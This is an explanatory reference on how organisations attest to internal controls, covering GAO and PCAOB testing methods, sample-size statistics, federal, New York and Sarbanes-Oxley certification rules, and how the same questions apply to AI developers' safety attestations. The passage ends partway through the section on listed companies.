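# Whether AI developers' safety attestations rest on tested controls

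## What an attestation about internal controls claims

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes internal control in *An Introduction to Internal Control* as the rules, processes and procedures that an organisation sets up so that it runs efficiently, reports accurately and obeys the law. A control is a single rule, check or technical barrier within that system, meant to prevent or detect a specific failure. For example, a hospital might lock its opioids in a cabinet to prevent theft and have a pharmacist count the tablets every week to detect it.

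An attestation is a written statement, signed or published by an organisation, that its own controls work. Many organisations make one every year. An attestation becomes a certification when a law or rule requires a named official to sign it. In an examination, by contrast, an independent party tests the controls and writes a conclusion.

"Attestation" here means a company's own signed assurance, which is how policy writers tend to use the word. To an accountant, an attestation engagement is work in which an outside practitioner reports on somebody else's claim, and an examination is the most thorough version. A reader told that a company has "attested controls" therefore needs to know who did the attesting.

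### One control, four claims

An employer might require its IT department to close a departing employee's computer accounts within one day, so that former employees can't read files or approve payments. If the chief executive signs a statement at the end of the year that the company controls departing employees' access, that statement could mean any of four things.

An attestation about an internal control may mean only that a rule has been written, approved and put in the staff handbook. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, distinguishes policies, which set out what management expects people to do, from procedures, which are the actions that carry the policies out. Under that distinction, the handbook is evidence only of the policy.

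The chief executive may be making the stronger claim that the rule would prevent or detect the failure if people carried it out as written. This is called design effectiveness, and judging it depends more on reasoning about the rule than on checking records. An assessor has to ask whether the IT department hears about every departure, including those of contractors who were never on the payroll, and whether closing the main account also shuts the person out of the payment system, which has its own passwords. If either answer is no, the technicians can follow the rule exactly and still leave a former contractor with access. GAO considers a design deficient when a necessary control is missing, or when the existing control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed.

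A claim that staff followed the rule all year is a claim about operating effectiveness. Testing it requires comparing the dates people left with the dates their accounts closed. An account that stayed open for nine days after someone left is a deviation, or a tested instance in which the control did not operate as written. GAO tells managers to determine whether staff applied the control as designed and at the relevant times in the period, how consistently they applied it, and by whom or by what means it was applied. If the company switched from a paper checklist to an automatic script in June, GAO would have management evaluate the two separately, because a spotless record for the script is no evidence that the checklist worked in the earlier months.

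Finally, the chief executive may mean that an outsider confirmed all this. How much that adds depends on what the outsider looked at. An independent consultant who reads the policy and finds it sensible has reviewed the design, but does not know whether anybody closed the accounts.

The four claims translate into a scale of evidence. At evidence level 1 there is only a statement. At level 2 somebody has reviewed the control's design. At level 3 the organisation has tested the control's operation, and at level 4 an independent party has tested it. The numbering is shorthand and does not come from an auditing standard. It grades the checking behind a statement, so a control at level 1 may work well, and one at level 4 may have failed its test. Testing a control's operation also does little good if the design is poor, because under GAO's definition a control cannot operate effectively unless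 the organisation first designed and implemented it effectively.

The signature looks the same whatever the level of evidence, and the signer often has wide discretion over what evidence to rely on. New York requires the heads of state agencies to certify each year that their controls over payments are sufficient. The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits the state's agencies, allows them to use "a variety of resources and techniques" to satisfy themselves. At the federal level, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Internal Control Reporting Requirements*, an instruction written under older rules, describes the yearly statement as the agency head's "informed judgment". It also requires the agency head to describe the analytical basis for the statement and how far the assessment reached into the agency's activities, which gives a reader some chance of working out the level of evidence.

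The New York State Division of the Budget asks each agency, in its *Internal Control Certification Instructions* (2024), to describe how it reviews and tests its controls, and to list the high-risk activities it reviewed that year along with the results. The Roosevelt Island Operating Corporation, the public body that runs a small residential island in New York City, returned its form dated 30 April 2025 with "Fully Compliant" ticked for all six requirements. The narrative lists no high-risk activities and gives no test results. It describes staff meetings, the yearly distribution of the handbook and an internal controls officer with an "open door" approach. The "annual internal audits" it mentions are consultations between that officer and department heads. An outside accounting firm takes a limited look at the controls while auditing the financial statements, but gives no formal opinion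 on whether they are effective.

The corporation's staff may well have tested more than they wrote down. The narrative mentions periodic assessments of whether people follow the policies, which would be level 3 evidence if it included the results. Without them, a reader has to treat the certificate as level 1.

### From the control to the signature

The official who signs the attestation almost never operates the control. In the leaver example, a technician closes the accounts, and several people stand between that technician and the chief executive. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Standards for Internal Control in New York State Government* (2016) describes a typical chain. Management divides the organisation into "assessable units", each with a distinct function and small enough for its manager to evaluate without enormous effort. A single bureau may contain five or more.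 Each unit's manager completes a self-assessment, which covers, among other things, whether the controls work as designed. An internal control officer, who in a company would probably sit in the compliance office, coordinates and reviews the self-assessments and reports to the head of the organisation, who signs the attestation.

*The New York State Internal Control Act Implementation Guide* (New York State Internal Control Task Force, 2006) gives the agency head ultimate responsibility for the internal control system, but gives managers primary responsibility because they know the risks and procedures in their own areas best. The signer therefore depends on information from people lower in the organization, and evidence can be lost each time that information is passed up.

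Evidence that a control worked can be missing from the start if the technician closes every account on time but keeps no record of it. A year later, nobody can show that the accounts were closed on time.

The unit manager comes next and assesses the unit's own controls. The Office of the New York State Comptroller accepts surveys, questionnaires, interviews, observation and specific testing of transactions as forms of self-assessment, and these differ a great deal in strength. A manager might tick "yes" beside a question about leavers' accounts out of belief, or after pulling the files of twenty leavers and comparing the dates. If the form has room only for the tick, the compliance office can't tell which the manager did. In both cases managers are grading their own department, which gives them some reason to be generous.

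The compliance office then condenses dozens of forms into a short summary, which can describe a nine-day delay in one unit as "minor timing issues" or omit it. Sometimes nobody reads the forms closely. Garceau and Buyce, two auditors in the New York comptroller's office, described an agency that claimed full compliance although its internal control officer had yet to review many of the self-assessments.

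The summary that reaches the signer may show mostly that no unit reported a problem. This is probably the most dangerous point in the chain, because the signer can easily conclude that every unit looked for problems and found none, when there may have been no testing at all.

The New York State Internal Control Task Force advised internal control officers to keep enough documentation for the comptroller's auditors to validate the certification independently. The comptroller's 2016 standards ask an agency's internal auditors to review and test the records that the internal control officer keeps to support the certification. Depending on what they find, the auditors may rely on the certification or review the controls directly instead.

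This only helps if the auditor is not the person who built the system. Under the comptroller's standards, the internal auditor can therefore almost never properly serve as internal control officer. Even a well-separated internal audit unit works for the organisation whose head signs the attestation, so its tests count as evidence level 3. External auditors are not part of the internal control system, according to GAO, and management remains responsible for the controls whatever the auditors conclude.

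### Reasonable assurance

Attestations usually offer "reasonable assurance" and seldom promise that nothing will go wrong. GAO contrasts reasonable assurance with absolute assurance, which no system of controls can give. Even a well-designed control can fail because of outside events, human error or bad judgement, or because managers override it or employees collude to get round it. In the leaver example, a clerk might mistype a departure date, or a director might tell the technicians to leave a friend's account open. Cost also limits assurance, since an employer could perhaps cut the permitted delay from a day to a minute but might spend more on this than the remaining risk is worth.

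So one deviation does not make an attestation false. GAO has management weigh each deficiency by its likely effect, its chance of causing harm, and its nature, including any sign of fraud. A receptionist's email account that stays open for two days is a small matter, but a payments administrator's account that stays open for two months may be a material weakness, a control failure serious enough that the organisation is not allowed to claim its controls are effective. Under the U.S. Coast Guard instruction, an agency head gives an unqualified statement if there are no material weaknesses and a qualified statement, which must name the weaknesses, if there are some. If the weaknesses are pervasive, or the agency has no process in place, the head must give a statement of no assurance.

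Reasonable assurance allows for the failures that remain after an organisation has designed a control properly and checked that it operates. The phrase is sometimes read as a general softening of the claim, which is too lenient because the organisation must still do the checking. A chief executive who was deceived by two colluding employees after staff had tested the leavers' accounts still had reasonable assurance, but one who never asked about testing did not, regardless of the wording they signed.

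### Where the yearly signature comes from

Yearly certification of controls in the United States goes back to the early 1980s, when, according to GAO, continuing concern about the poor condition of federal controls and accounting systems led Congress to legislate. The *Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982* requires the head of each executive agency to sign a yearly statement, based on an evaluation, on whether the agency's controls fully comply with the act. The statement goes to the President and Congress and, except for secret information, to the public. New York followed with its Internal Control Act of 1987. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's text of the *Internal Control Act* gives agency heads six duties, such as maintaining a system of controls and appointing an internal control officer, but does not require them to certify. The governor's budget office added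 the yearly certificate through its policy manual. Hapeman's *Who's minding the store?* recounts that a State Assembly report found pervasive non-compliance in 1999, when the act became permanent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which brought certification to companies listed on US stock exchanges. Their chief executives and chief financial officers must certify the financial reports and the controls behind them, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also report on those controls.

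### The same question for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make similar statements. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It typically describes safeguards, which are controls that limit what a model does, restrict who can use it or protect it from theft. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions and the protection around the files that hold the trained model. Some developers publish frameworks voluntarily, and recent statutes require some to do so.

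Developers also publish capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. These can show that a safeguard is necessary, but they are not evidence that it works, just as a departing employee's ability to approve payments is not evidence that anyone closed her account. When a developer states that its safeguards work, the questions are therefore almost the same as those about the employee's account: has anyone tested the safeguards, over what period, and did the tester work for the developer?

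## How an organisation tests whether a control works

Auditors have an established procedure for testing whether a control works, and an organisation can use it to test its own controls. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual, Volume 1* (2026), published jointly with the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, describes the procedure for audits of federal agencies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, sets out the equivalent in its standard *AS 2201*. Both documents cover controls over financial reporting, but most of the method applies to any control that should operate on identifiable occasions, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within one day.

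### Stating the risk and walking one case through

The tester starts with the failure that the control is supposed to stop. The PCAOB suggests that auditors ask "what could go wrong?" in each significant account. In the leaver example, a former employee could still read files or approve a payment. The tester then writes down who has to do what, and by when, to prevent this. A rule that the IT department will close accounts "promptly" cannot be tested until somebody sets a deadline.

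The tester also has to define what counts as a deviation. GAO has auditors write the definition in their worksheet before they select any items, and gives the example of an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled. For leavers, a deviation might be any account still open 24 hours after the person's last shift ended. A tester who hasn't defined this in advance will be tempted to pass an account that closed after 26 hours.

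When several controls address the same risk, the PCAOB lets auditors skip testing the redundant ones, unless redundancy is itself one of the company's aims. The PCAOB also expects auditors to gather more evidence for a control that is more likely to fail or whose failure would do more damage.

The tester usually judges the design by doing a walkthrough, following a single case from beginning to end using the same documents and systems as the staff. For an engineer who resigned in March, the tester would read the resignation letter, find the entry in the personnel system, see how the IT department learned of the resignation, and check both the main account and the payment system. At each point, the tester asks the people doing the work what they think the procedure requires. The PCAOB wants some of these questions to cover other kinds of case as well. Asking what happens when a contractor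 leaves, for example, might reveal that contractors never appear in the personnel system.

The PCAOB considers such a walkthrough ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. The walkthrough also shows whether anybody uses the control, which auditors call implementation. A well-designed control can exist without ever having been put into use. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), which covers controls that depend on computer systems, treats implementation separately from design and operation.

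If auditors find that a control is badly designed, GAO does not require them to test its operation. They report the flaw and look for another control that might cover the same risk.

### Listing the occasions and choosing a sample

If the design is sound, the tester needs a list of every time the control should have operated during the period. Auditors call this the population. For the leaver control, it is every departure during the year.

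The tester should take the list of leavers from payroll and contractor records, and perhaps compare it with returned building passes. The IT department's log of closed accounts is easier to get, but it omits any leaver whom nobody reported to the department, so a sample from it can never include the worst failures. GAO has auditors describe where the population came from and test whether it is complete and valid before they rely on it. A careless test probably goes wrong most easily at this step, because a sample from an incomplete list can show no failures even when the control has failed.

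An employer with several offices has to decide whether to sample them as one population. GAO allows auditors to combine locations if the controls at each are parts of one overall system. Whether they are depends on how uniform the controls are, how far local managers can change them and how much central oversight there is. If one office closes accounts with its own script, it needs its own sample.

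The number of items to test depends on how often the control operates. If it operates once or twice a year, the auditor may have to test every occasion. GAO suggests two items for a quarterly control, two to four for a monthly one, three to eight for one that runs twice a month and five to nine for a weekly one. Auditors choose these items by judgement and can't project the result to the items they didn't test, so they have to weigh it alongside other evidence, such as the walkthrough and the competence of the staff.

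For controls that operate daily or more often, GAO generally expects a statistical sample. The auditor picks items at random from the whole population, usually with software, regardless of their size or other special features. If the IT manager chose the items, the sample would not be random.

### What a clean sample supports

If a control fails on a proportion p of occasions (the deviation rate), the chance that a randomly chosen item shows no failure is 1 − p. The chance that n randomly chosen items all show no failure is (1 − p)^n, provided the population is much larger than the sample. A higher deviation rate therefore makes a sample with no failures less likely.

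The tester chooses a confidence level c, often 90 per cent, and looks for the deviation rate at which an all-clean sample would have a chance of only 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If a sample of items shows no deviations from the control, the upper limit on the deviation rate is the highest rate still consistent with that result at the chosen confidence level. With 25 items and 90 per cent confidence, the limit is 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or 8.8 per cent. With 45 items, it falls to 5.0 per cent. A limit of 5.0 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 59 items.

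If the tester finds one deviation, the calculation must include the probability of one deviation as well as the probability of none, so the tester solves (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1 − c. For a sample of 45 items at 90 per cent confidence, the limit rises from 5.0 per cent with no deviations to about 8.4 per cent with one.

GAO prints its own tables, built around a "tolerable rate of deviation", the highest rate that the auditor is willing to accept. They agree closely with the formula:

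| Random items | Deviations | Confidence | Highest rate consistent with the result | Tolerable rate in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 90% | 8.8% | not listed |
| 32 | 0 | 80% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 45 | 0 | 90% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 45 | 1 | 90% | 8.4% | 10% |
| 45 | 2 | 90% | 11.4% | fails at 10% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 5.0% | 5% (with 58 items) |
| 78 | 1 | 90% | 4.9% | 5% |

GAO's sample sizes differ from the formula's only at 95 per cent confidence, where GAO asks for 58 items and the formula gives 59. A sample of 58 with no failures gives 94.9 per cent confidence, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The manual's figures assume a population of more than 5,000. For smaller populations a specialist can calculate a smaller sample, though the reduction is generally slight unless the full sample would exceed a tenth of the population.

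A 5 per cent limit means that if the control failed more than 5 per cent of the time, there would be less than a one in ten chance of finding no failures in a sample of 45. The true rate may be lower, and may well be zero. But an employer with 6,000 departures a year could find no failures in its sample and still have as many as 300 accounts that stayed open too long.

If a control fails once in a thousand occasions, a random sample of 45 items has about a 4 per cent chance of including a failure. An auditor would need 2,302 items with no failures to conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. An employer can perhaps tolerate a few late account closures, so 45 items may be enough to test that control, but they would provide very little evidence about a control that must almost never fail. GAO accepts 90 per cent confidence partly because auditors generally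 get further evidence about the same controls from walkthroughs, interviews, observation and direct checks of the financial accounts.

### Asking, watching, inspecting and redoing

The tester has to find out whether the control operated for each item in the sample. PCAOB ranks the methods for doing this by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people produces the least, followed by watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again, which produces the most. GAO classes performing the control again as a form of inspection, but describes much the same activities.

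Asking staff takes little effort, and a tester who doesn't ask will probably misunderstand the records. But a technician who says "we always close accounts the same day" may be describing the rule or a normal week, and may have forgotten August, when two colleagues were away. The technician also can't know about leavers whom nobody reported. Some people will slant their answers to protect themselves or their department. GAO considers answers more reliable when they are specific, written, and given by several competent, independent people, but four technicians who never heard about the contractors can all give the same wrong answer. Neither GAO nor PCAOB accepts asking alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective.

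Watching a technician close an account shows that the technician knows how to do it. GAO considers observation highly reliable evidence for the time the auditor is present, but no evidence for any other time. People may also take more care when an auditor is watching.

Inspecting records lets the tester check the whole year. For each of the 45 leavers, the tester compares the time of departure in the personnel file with the time their account was closed in the system log. Records often show that somebody completed a step, but not how well. A manager may initial a list of active accounts after an hour of checking or a few seconds of scrolling, so GAO generally has auditors ask or watch the people who initialled documents to learn what they did before initialling. Manuals and flowcharts are records too, but they are evidence only of how a control was designed.

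A tester can avoid relying on the initials by redoing the control. The tester independently checks the list that the manager reviewed for leavers the manager missed. For an account closure, the tester might query the payment system directly instead of trusting a ticket marked "done". Redoing a control takes longer than the other methods, so auditors tend to combine it with them.

When a control leaves no record, GAO has auditors watch it during the audit period, ask how it operated at other times and read the relevant policies. There is no formula for how much of this evidence is enough.

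A year without incidents also does not by itself show that a control works. For financial controls, PCAOB does not let an auditor infer that a control is effective from finding no errors in the accounts. The auditor has to test the control directly. If no former employee misused an account during the year, the technicians may have closed every account on time, or no former employee may have tried to use one.

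### Recording deviations and finding their cause

The tester records a result for every selected item. If a record is missing and no other procedure can settle what happened, GAO has the auditor count the item as a deviation, unless the missing items are too few to change the conclusion. A technician may have closed the account and lost the ticket, but a softer rule would reward poor record-keeping. If the control never applied to an item, for example because an employee withdrew her resignation, the tester replaces that item with another randomly chosen leaver.

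A tester should not keep sampling until the result improves. GAO tells auditors not to add items and then use the standard tables to evaluate the enlarged sample. Suppose the true deviation rate is 5 per cent. A tester who samples 45 items will find no deviations, and so wrongly pass the control, about 10 per cent of the time. If a tester who finds one deviation may draw 33 more items and pass the control when they are all clean, because the table accepts one deviation in 78, the chance of wrongly passing it rises to about 14 per cent, even though the tester would still report 90 per cent confidence.

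The tester then finds out why each deviation happened. GAO says causes can include changes in key personnel, seasonal surges in volume and human error. A mistyped date is probably an isolated slip. But if a closure was late because the only trained technician was on leave, the closures for every departure in those weeks may have been late, and the tester should look at them separately. The control may still have been effective in the other months, and GAO lets auditors conclude separately on the part of the year when it worked, though they must still report the deficiency.

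### Judging how serious a failure is

A deviation is one occasion on which a control was not carried out properly. Auditors call the control deficient if they judge that it cannot be relied on to prevent or catch the failure in time. GAO has fairly mechanical rules for deciding this from the number of deviations. For a financial control that the auditor expected to be strong, one deviation in a sample of 45 allows the auditor to lower the rating by one step, and two or more mean that the control is not operating effectively. A control over legal compliance or day-to-day operations fails if the sample of 45 contains a single deviation.

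The PCAOB leaves more to judgement. It does not require a control to operate without any deviation. It also says that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective. This makes sense because two bad files can be enough to show that a control is ineffective, even though 45 good files would leave some doubt about whether it is effective.

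The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a failure and how large that failure could be. Under PCAOB standards, a deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the financial statements, even if no such error has occurred. By the same reasoning, a payments administrator's account that stayed open for two months is serious even if the logs show nobody used it.

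Several lesser deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account. But a second control may limit the damage. For example, a stray user account is less dangerous if every payment needs a second person's approval. GAO has auditors obtain evidence that such a compensating control is well designed, in use and operating effectively, rather than take management's word for it.

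### Retesting repairs and covering the last months

The tester has to treat a repaired control as a new one, with a population that starts on the day of the repair. The PCAOB requires a new control to have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test it. A monthly control repaired in mid-November will have operated only once or twice by the end of December, which gives the tester very little evidence.

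The tester may also need to examine the old control, depending on whether the final statement covers a single date or a whole period. PCAOB asks for an opinion on controls as of a single date, so the auditor may ignore a replaced control if the new one has run for long enough. GAO has auditors assess risk over the whole period, so they generally test both controls, provided the old one was well designed and in use. A company could truthfully say that its controls were effective on 31 December even if they had been ineffective for ten months of the year, so readers of an attestation need to check which dates it covers.

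Auditors rarely leave all their testing until the end of the year. Under GAO's approach, they may test the first nine or ten months and then do limited further work on the remainder, which is called rolling the results forward. The amount of further work depends on the risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the number of months left and the chance that something has changed. PCAOB lets auditors rely on inquiry alone for this work when the risk is low. GAO is stricter and expects them to inspect some documents or watch some controls in operation, even if management asserts that nothing has changed. The stricter rule seems wiser for an organisation testing itself, since the person asking and the person answering are colleagues.

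Alternatively, the tester can estimate how many more people will leave during the year and draw one sample for the whole year in advance. GAO recommends estimating on the high side. If the estimate is too low, the last people to leave that year cannot be selected.

### Keeping the papers

If the tester keeps only the conclusion, the work is of limited use to anyone else. GAO's standard is that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work should be able to understand from the papers what the testers did, when, how much they tested and what they found. For a sample, this means recording the purpose of the test, what counts as a deviation, the population and the period it covers, how the sample was selected and its size. GAO adds a list of the items tested, the checks on whether the population was complete, and the results.

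An outsider with these papers could pull the same 45 files and check whether the results match. The papers also help keep detail from being lost between the technician and the chief executive, because the compliance office receives "45 tested, one late by nine days, cause unknown" and can pass that on instead of just a ticked box.

### Why auditors may test an automated control once

A technician can follow a rule one day and forget it the next, so the tester needs to check many occasions. A program that disables an account whenever the personnel system records a departure will behave the same way each time unless something has changed. If its logic is fixed, the tester learns about as much from one careful test of each kind of case as from 45 tests of that kind. The tester might enter an ordinary resignation, a contractor's departure and a departure with a date in the past, and see what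 the program does with each.

PCAOB applies similar reasoning across years, though it does not prescribe a sample of one. Fully automated controls are generally not subject to human lapses, so an auditor may test one thoroughly to establish a baseline and, in later years, conclude that it still works without repeating the test. PCAOB calls this benchmarking and allows it only if the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, for instance by checking the dates on which the company compiled its programs.

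An unchanged program can still stop working if the data it uses change. A program that calculates interest depends on its table of rates, and a control built for positive amounts will fail once negative amounts appear. In the leaver example, a script that identifies people by payroll number would keep running without errors but miss every contractor who doesn't have one. The PCAOB therefore has auditors establish a new baseline from time to time.

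With a single test, the tester no longer needs to check 45 closures, but does need to know who can change the script, who approves changes and whether anyone bypassed that approval during the year. GAO warns that without effective general controls, the controls that depend on them may also be ineffective. Some auditors test the general controls first and skip the rest if those fail. Relying on a single test also requires fixed logic and controlled changes, which not every AI safeguard has.

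Many controls are only partly automatic. If a script sends a technician a list of accounts it could not close, the tester can test once whether the script produces the list, but has to check a sample of what the technician did with it.

### Evidence levels 1 to 4 in practice

The steps of a control test show what each of this reference's four evidence levels means in practice. A level applies to one control over one period, so a company may have level 4 evidence for its payment approvals and level 1 evidence for its handling of former employees' accounts.

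At level 1, the chief executive states that the company closes leavers' accounts within a day, and can point to the staff handbook. If technicians say in interviews that they follow the handbook, the evidence stays at level 1, because their answers are only more statements.

At level 2, somebody has examined whether the control would work. A compliance officer might follow one engineer's departure through every system, find that the process leaves out contractors, and get the company to fix this. The officer then has good reason to think the design is sound and has seen the control operate once. The PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough may sometimes provide enough evidence that a control works in practice, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did. On this scale, a walkthrough stays at level 2 unless the tester also has evidence about the rest of the period.

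At level 3, the organisation has tested the control's operation. For example, its internal auditors draw 45 departures at random from payroll and contractor records, compare each departure date with the date the account closed, and find one account that closed nine days late. They then investigate the cause and report a possible deviation rate of up to 8.4 per cent. This is still level 3, despite the disappointing result. A manager who looks at three convenient files could also report that "we tested the control", and a reader told only that couldn't distinguish the manager's check from the auditors' work. The sample size, the method of selection and the period therefore matter as much as the level.

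At level 4, an independent party has tested the control and written a conclusion. An outside accounting firm might draw its own sample of 45 departures, or redo some of the internal auditors' work and extend it. The PCAOB lets outside auditors use work by a company's own staff, but less of it as the risk rises. They may not use work by people with low objectivity or low competence, even if those people are strong in the other.

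A contractor that runs part of a company's systems may give the company a report by the contractor's own auditor. If the report describes the controls without testing them, PCAOB treats it as no evidence of operating effectiveness, which would make it level 2 at best. Even a report with full tests may exclude the contractor's subcontractors, as GAO points out, and the reader then has no evidence about their work.

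The tester's independence also needs checking. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual, Volume 2* (2026) suggests asking audit firms to describe all their other recent work for the organisation, since a firm that earns substantial consulting income from a client may hesitate to fail it. A consultant who designed the leaver process and then tested it would be assessing their own work, and the result would be closer to level 3 than to level 4.

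## What testing annual certification rules require

Testing controls takes staff time and often outside fees, so an organisation that must certify its controls every year has little reason to test much more than the rule requires. The most useful fact about a certification rule is therefore the lowest evidence level an official needs to sign and still comply. In US rules, that minimum ranges from level 1 to level 4, and governments tend to require less of their own agencies than of private companies.

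### Federal agencies

The heads of federal agencies sign their yearly statements under the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act. GAO sets the standards that controls should meet in the Green Book. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management, issues Circular A-123, which explains how to evaluate the controls and report the result.

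The Green Book divides internal control into five components, such as risk assessment and monitoring, supported by 17 principles. GAO adapted this structure from a framework by a private body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). New York State and most listed companies also use COSO's framework. If a principle fails, the component it supports fails too, and managers can't call the system effective if any component has failed.

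GAO revised the Green Book in 2025, and the new version first applies to statements for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. Managers must now document the results of their risk assessments, a process for dealing with changes that could make their controls obsolete, and the results of their monitoring.

Agencies can largely decide how to find out whether a control works. GAO lists inquiries, observations and reviews among the possible methods, and allows an evaluation to be a self-assessment. It mentions testing as one kind of routine monitoring, but only as guidance. An agency could probably meet this part of the Green Book by interviewing its staff and writing up the answers, although GAO's own auditors would not accept interviews alone as evidence that a control is effective.

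OMB reissued Circular A-123 on 10 March 2026, replacing all earlier versions but leaving four appendices in force. Under the new text, management uses its judgement to decide whether each of the 17 principles is "designed, implemented, and operating effectively" (OMB, 2026). The main text sets no sample size or selection method, and it does not require agencies to assess any particular business function. An agency may choose to review its cybersecurity, for example, if weaknesses there could affect its overall assurance.

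OMB includes a worked example with an imaginary agency. Nobody at the agency has documented the senior council's reviews of risk assessments, but management rates the relevant principle effective because other controls compensate. Management also passes another principle because the deficiency affects only a small part of the agency. Two principles fail, one because ethics training is inadequate and the other because management does not take necessary corrective action. The component therefore fails, and so does the whole system. The rules for combining the ratings are strict, but the ratings are opinions, and the example contains no test results to support them.

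The definition of a material weakness gives the signer further discretion. For controls over operations, OMB defines it as a deficiency that the agency head determines is severe enough to report outside the agency. The official with an interest in signing a clean statement therefore also decides whether a deficiency rules one out. A failed principle also counts as a material weakness, but management rates the principles. OMB uses a more objective test, close to the PCAOB's, only for external financial reporting.

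OMB asks for better evidence when an agency claims to have repaired a control. The agency has to track, test and verify the corrective action, and should declare the deficiency corrected only after validating the repair and documenting the evidence. An agency that finds and fixes a fault may therefore have to prove more than one that never looked for faults.

Agencies should keep enough documentation to support their statements, but they keep it internally, and the published statement needs only essential information. OMB's model for a clean statement offers reasonable assurance that controls "were operating effectively as of September 30" and has no place to report how many controls were tested. It also covers a single day, whereas GAO has managers evaluate how a control operated over a period.

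OMB tells agencies to conduct regular audits, and an agency's inspector general can examine the records. But no outsider has to give an opinion on the controls before the agency head signs, and the circular sets no penalty for an unsupported statement. Officials' performance appraisals may reflect how well they resolve material weaknesses, which gives them little reason to identify any. An agency head can comply by relying on a documented judgement, so the circular guarantees evidence level 2 at best.

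Agencies have faced stricter testing rules before. GAO's *Financial Management* (2005) reported that OMB relaxed the assessment requirements in 1995, letting agencies choose their own tools, and strengthened them again for financial reporting in 2004. OMB (2006), answering agencies' questions about the stricter rules, required "direct testing of key controls to determine operating effectiveness". In 2018, OMB replaced the appendix containing those rules and let management choose the testing again.

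OMB and GAO now also disagree about GAO's authority. Nextgov/FCW's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026) reported that OMB's director, Russell Vought, criticized earlier versions of the circular for deferring too much to GAO, whose views he does not consider binding on the executive branch. GAO replied that the law makes both bodies responsible for federal internal control, in consultation with each other. The dispute has changed the criteria little so far, since OMB's list of 17 principles closely follows the Green Book's. It could matter more if GAO tried to require testing that OMB did not want.

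### New York's agencies and public authorities

Item B-350 of New York's state budget manual requires state agency heads to sign a yearly certificate by 30 April. The Roosevelt Island Operating Corporation filled in this certificate. It covers compliance with the six duties in the Internal Control Act, which is different from certifying that the controls work.

Several of the duties mostly require an agency to have something in place, such as written guidelines, a policy statement for staff and an internal control officer. In the presentation *Annual Internal Control Certification Update*, Lukacs (2012), an examiner in the state's budget division, called these "the easy part" because an agency can do them once and then refresh them occasionally. He put training and the review of controls in the hard part because both take work all year. An agency could therefore meet most of the six duties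 without testing any controls.

New York has taken its criteria for controls from COSO since January 2018, according to *NYS Internal Control Review Programs*, a presentation by NYSICA, the state's association of internal control staff. Agencies apply COSO's 2013 framework through the state comptroller's standards.

The second question on B-350, about how agencies test their controls and what they found, comes closest to requiring a test. The Roosevelt Island corporation left out the results in 2025 and still claimed full compliance. It had made the same claim in April 2024, on the same New York State Division of the Budget form, with a very similar description of its routines. The similarity doesn't prove copying, since a small organisation's routines may not change much in a year, but Lukacs had warned in 2012 about stale reports in which agencies changed only the dates.

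The budget division can ask for more. *B-350 2018-19 Summary* (Joyner, 2019) explains that an agency that admits partial compliance must supply a corrective plan and a completion date, then report back on that date. The division uses the same follow-up form when an answer lacks detail. Agencies therefore have an incentive to claim full compliance, because admitting a gap always brings extra paperwork, while claiming full compliance brings it only if someone in the division notices that the answer lacks detail. The rule guarantees level 1 evidence, and state auditors have found agencies that certified without adequate support.

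Agency heads also sign the comptroller's yearly certificate about payments, and they choose their own evidence for it. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Certification of internal controls over the payment process* is more specific about the controls. Where feasible, agencies must have different people register vendors, order goods, receive them and pay for them.

New York's Public Authorities Law covers public authorities, which are state-created corporations that run services such as bridges and transit. An authority's annual report must contain "an assessment of the effectiveness of its internal control structure and procedures", one item in a long list of required contents. A separate law places a similar duty on the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's subway and buses. The New York State Senate publishes the text of both laws.

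The MTA's latest assessment shows how little such a document needs to contain. On 27 March 2026, the agency's chief ethics, risk and compliance officer sent the board's audit committee a memo of less than a page, *Management Assessment* (Kearse, 2026). He certified that management had "documented and assessed" the MTA's controls for 2025, named four sets of criteria, including COSO's and the state comptroller's, and concluded that the controls were effective as of 31 December.

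The memo does not describe any tests. Kearse wrote that "to the extent that deficiencies were identified" the MTA had developed plans to correct them, so the committee can't tell from the memo how many deficiencies were found, if any. He also didn't say how many controls management assessed or who assessed them. The MTA may hold extensive test results, and the committee may have seen them separately, but the memo alone provides only level 1 evidence. The list of criteria doesn't raise the level, because it identifies the standard management used but not how anyone checked the controls against it.

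### Listed companies

Companies listed on US stock exchanges face three layers of rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a personal certification with every quarterly and annual report. They accept responsibility for the controls, confirm that they have evaluated them and present their conclusions. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiencies and any fraud involving managers or others with important roles in the controls. The section does not prescribe how to test the controls. Many chief executives ask managers below them to sign similar statements first, which spreads the responsibility but may only add more signatures at level 1. Section 302 belongs at level 2 because the officers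 must at least evaluate the controls.

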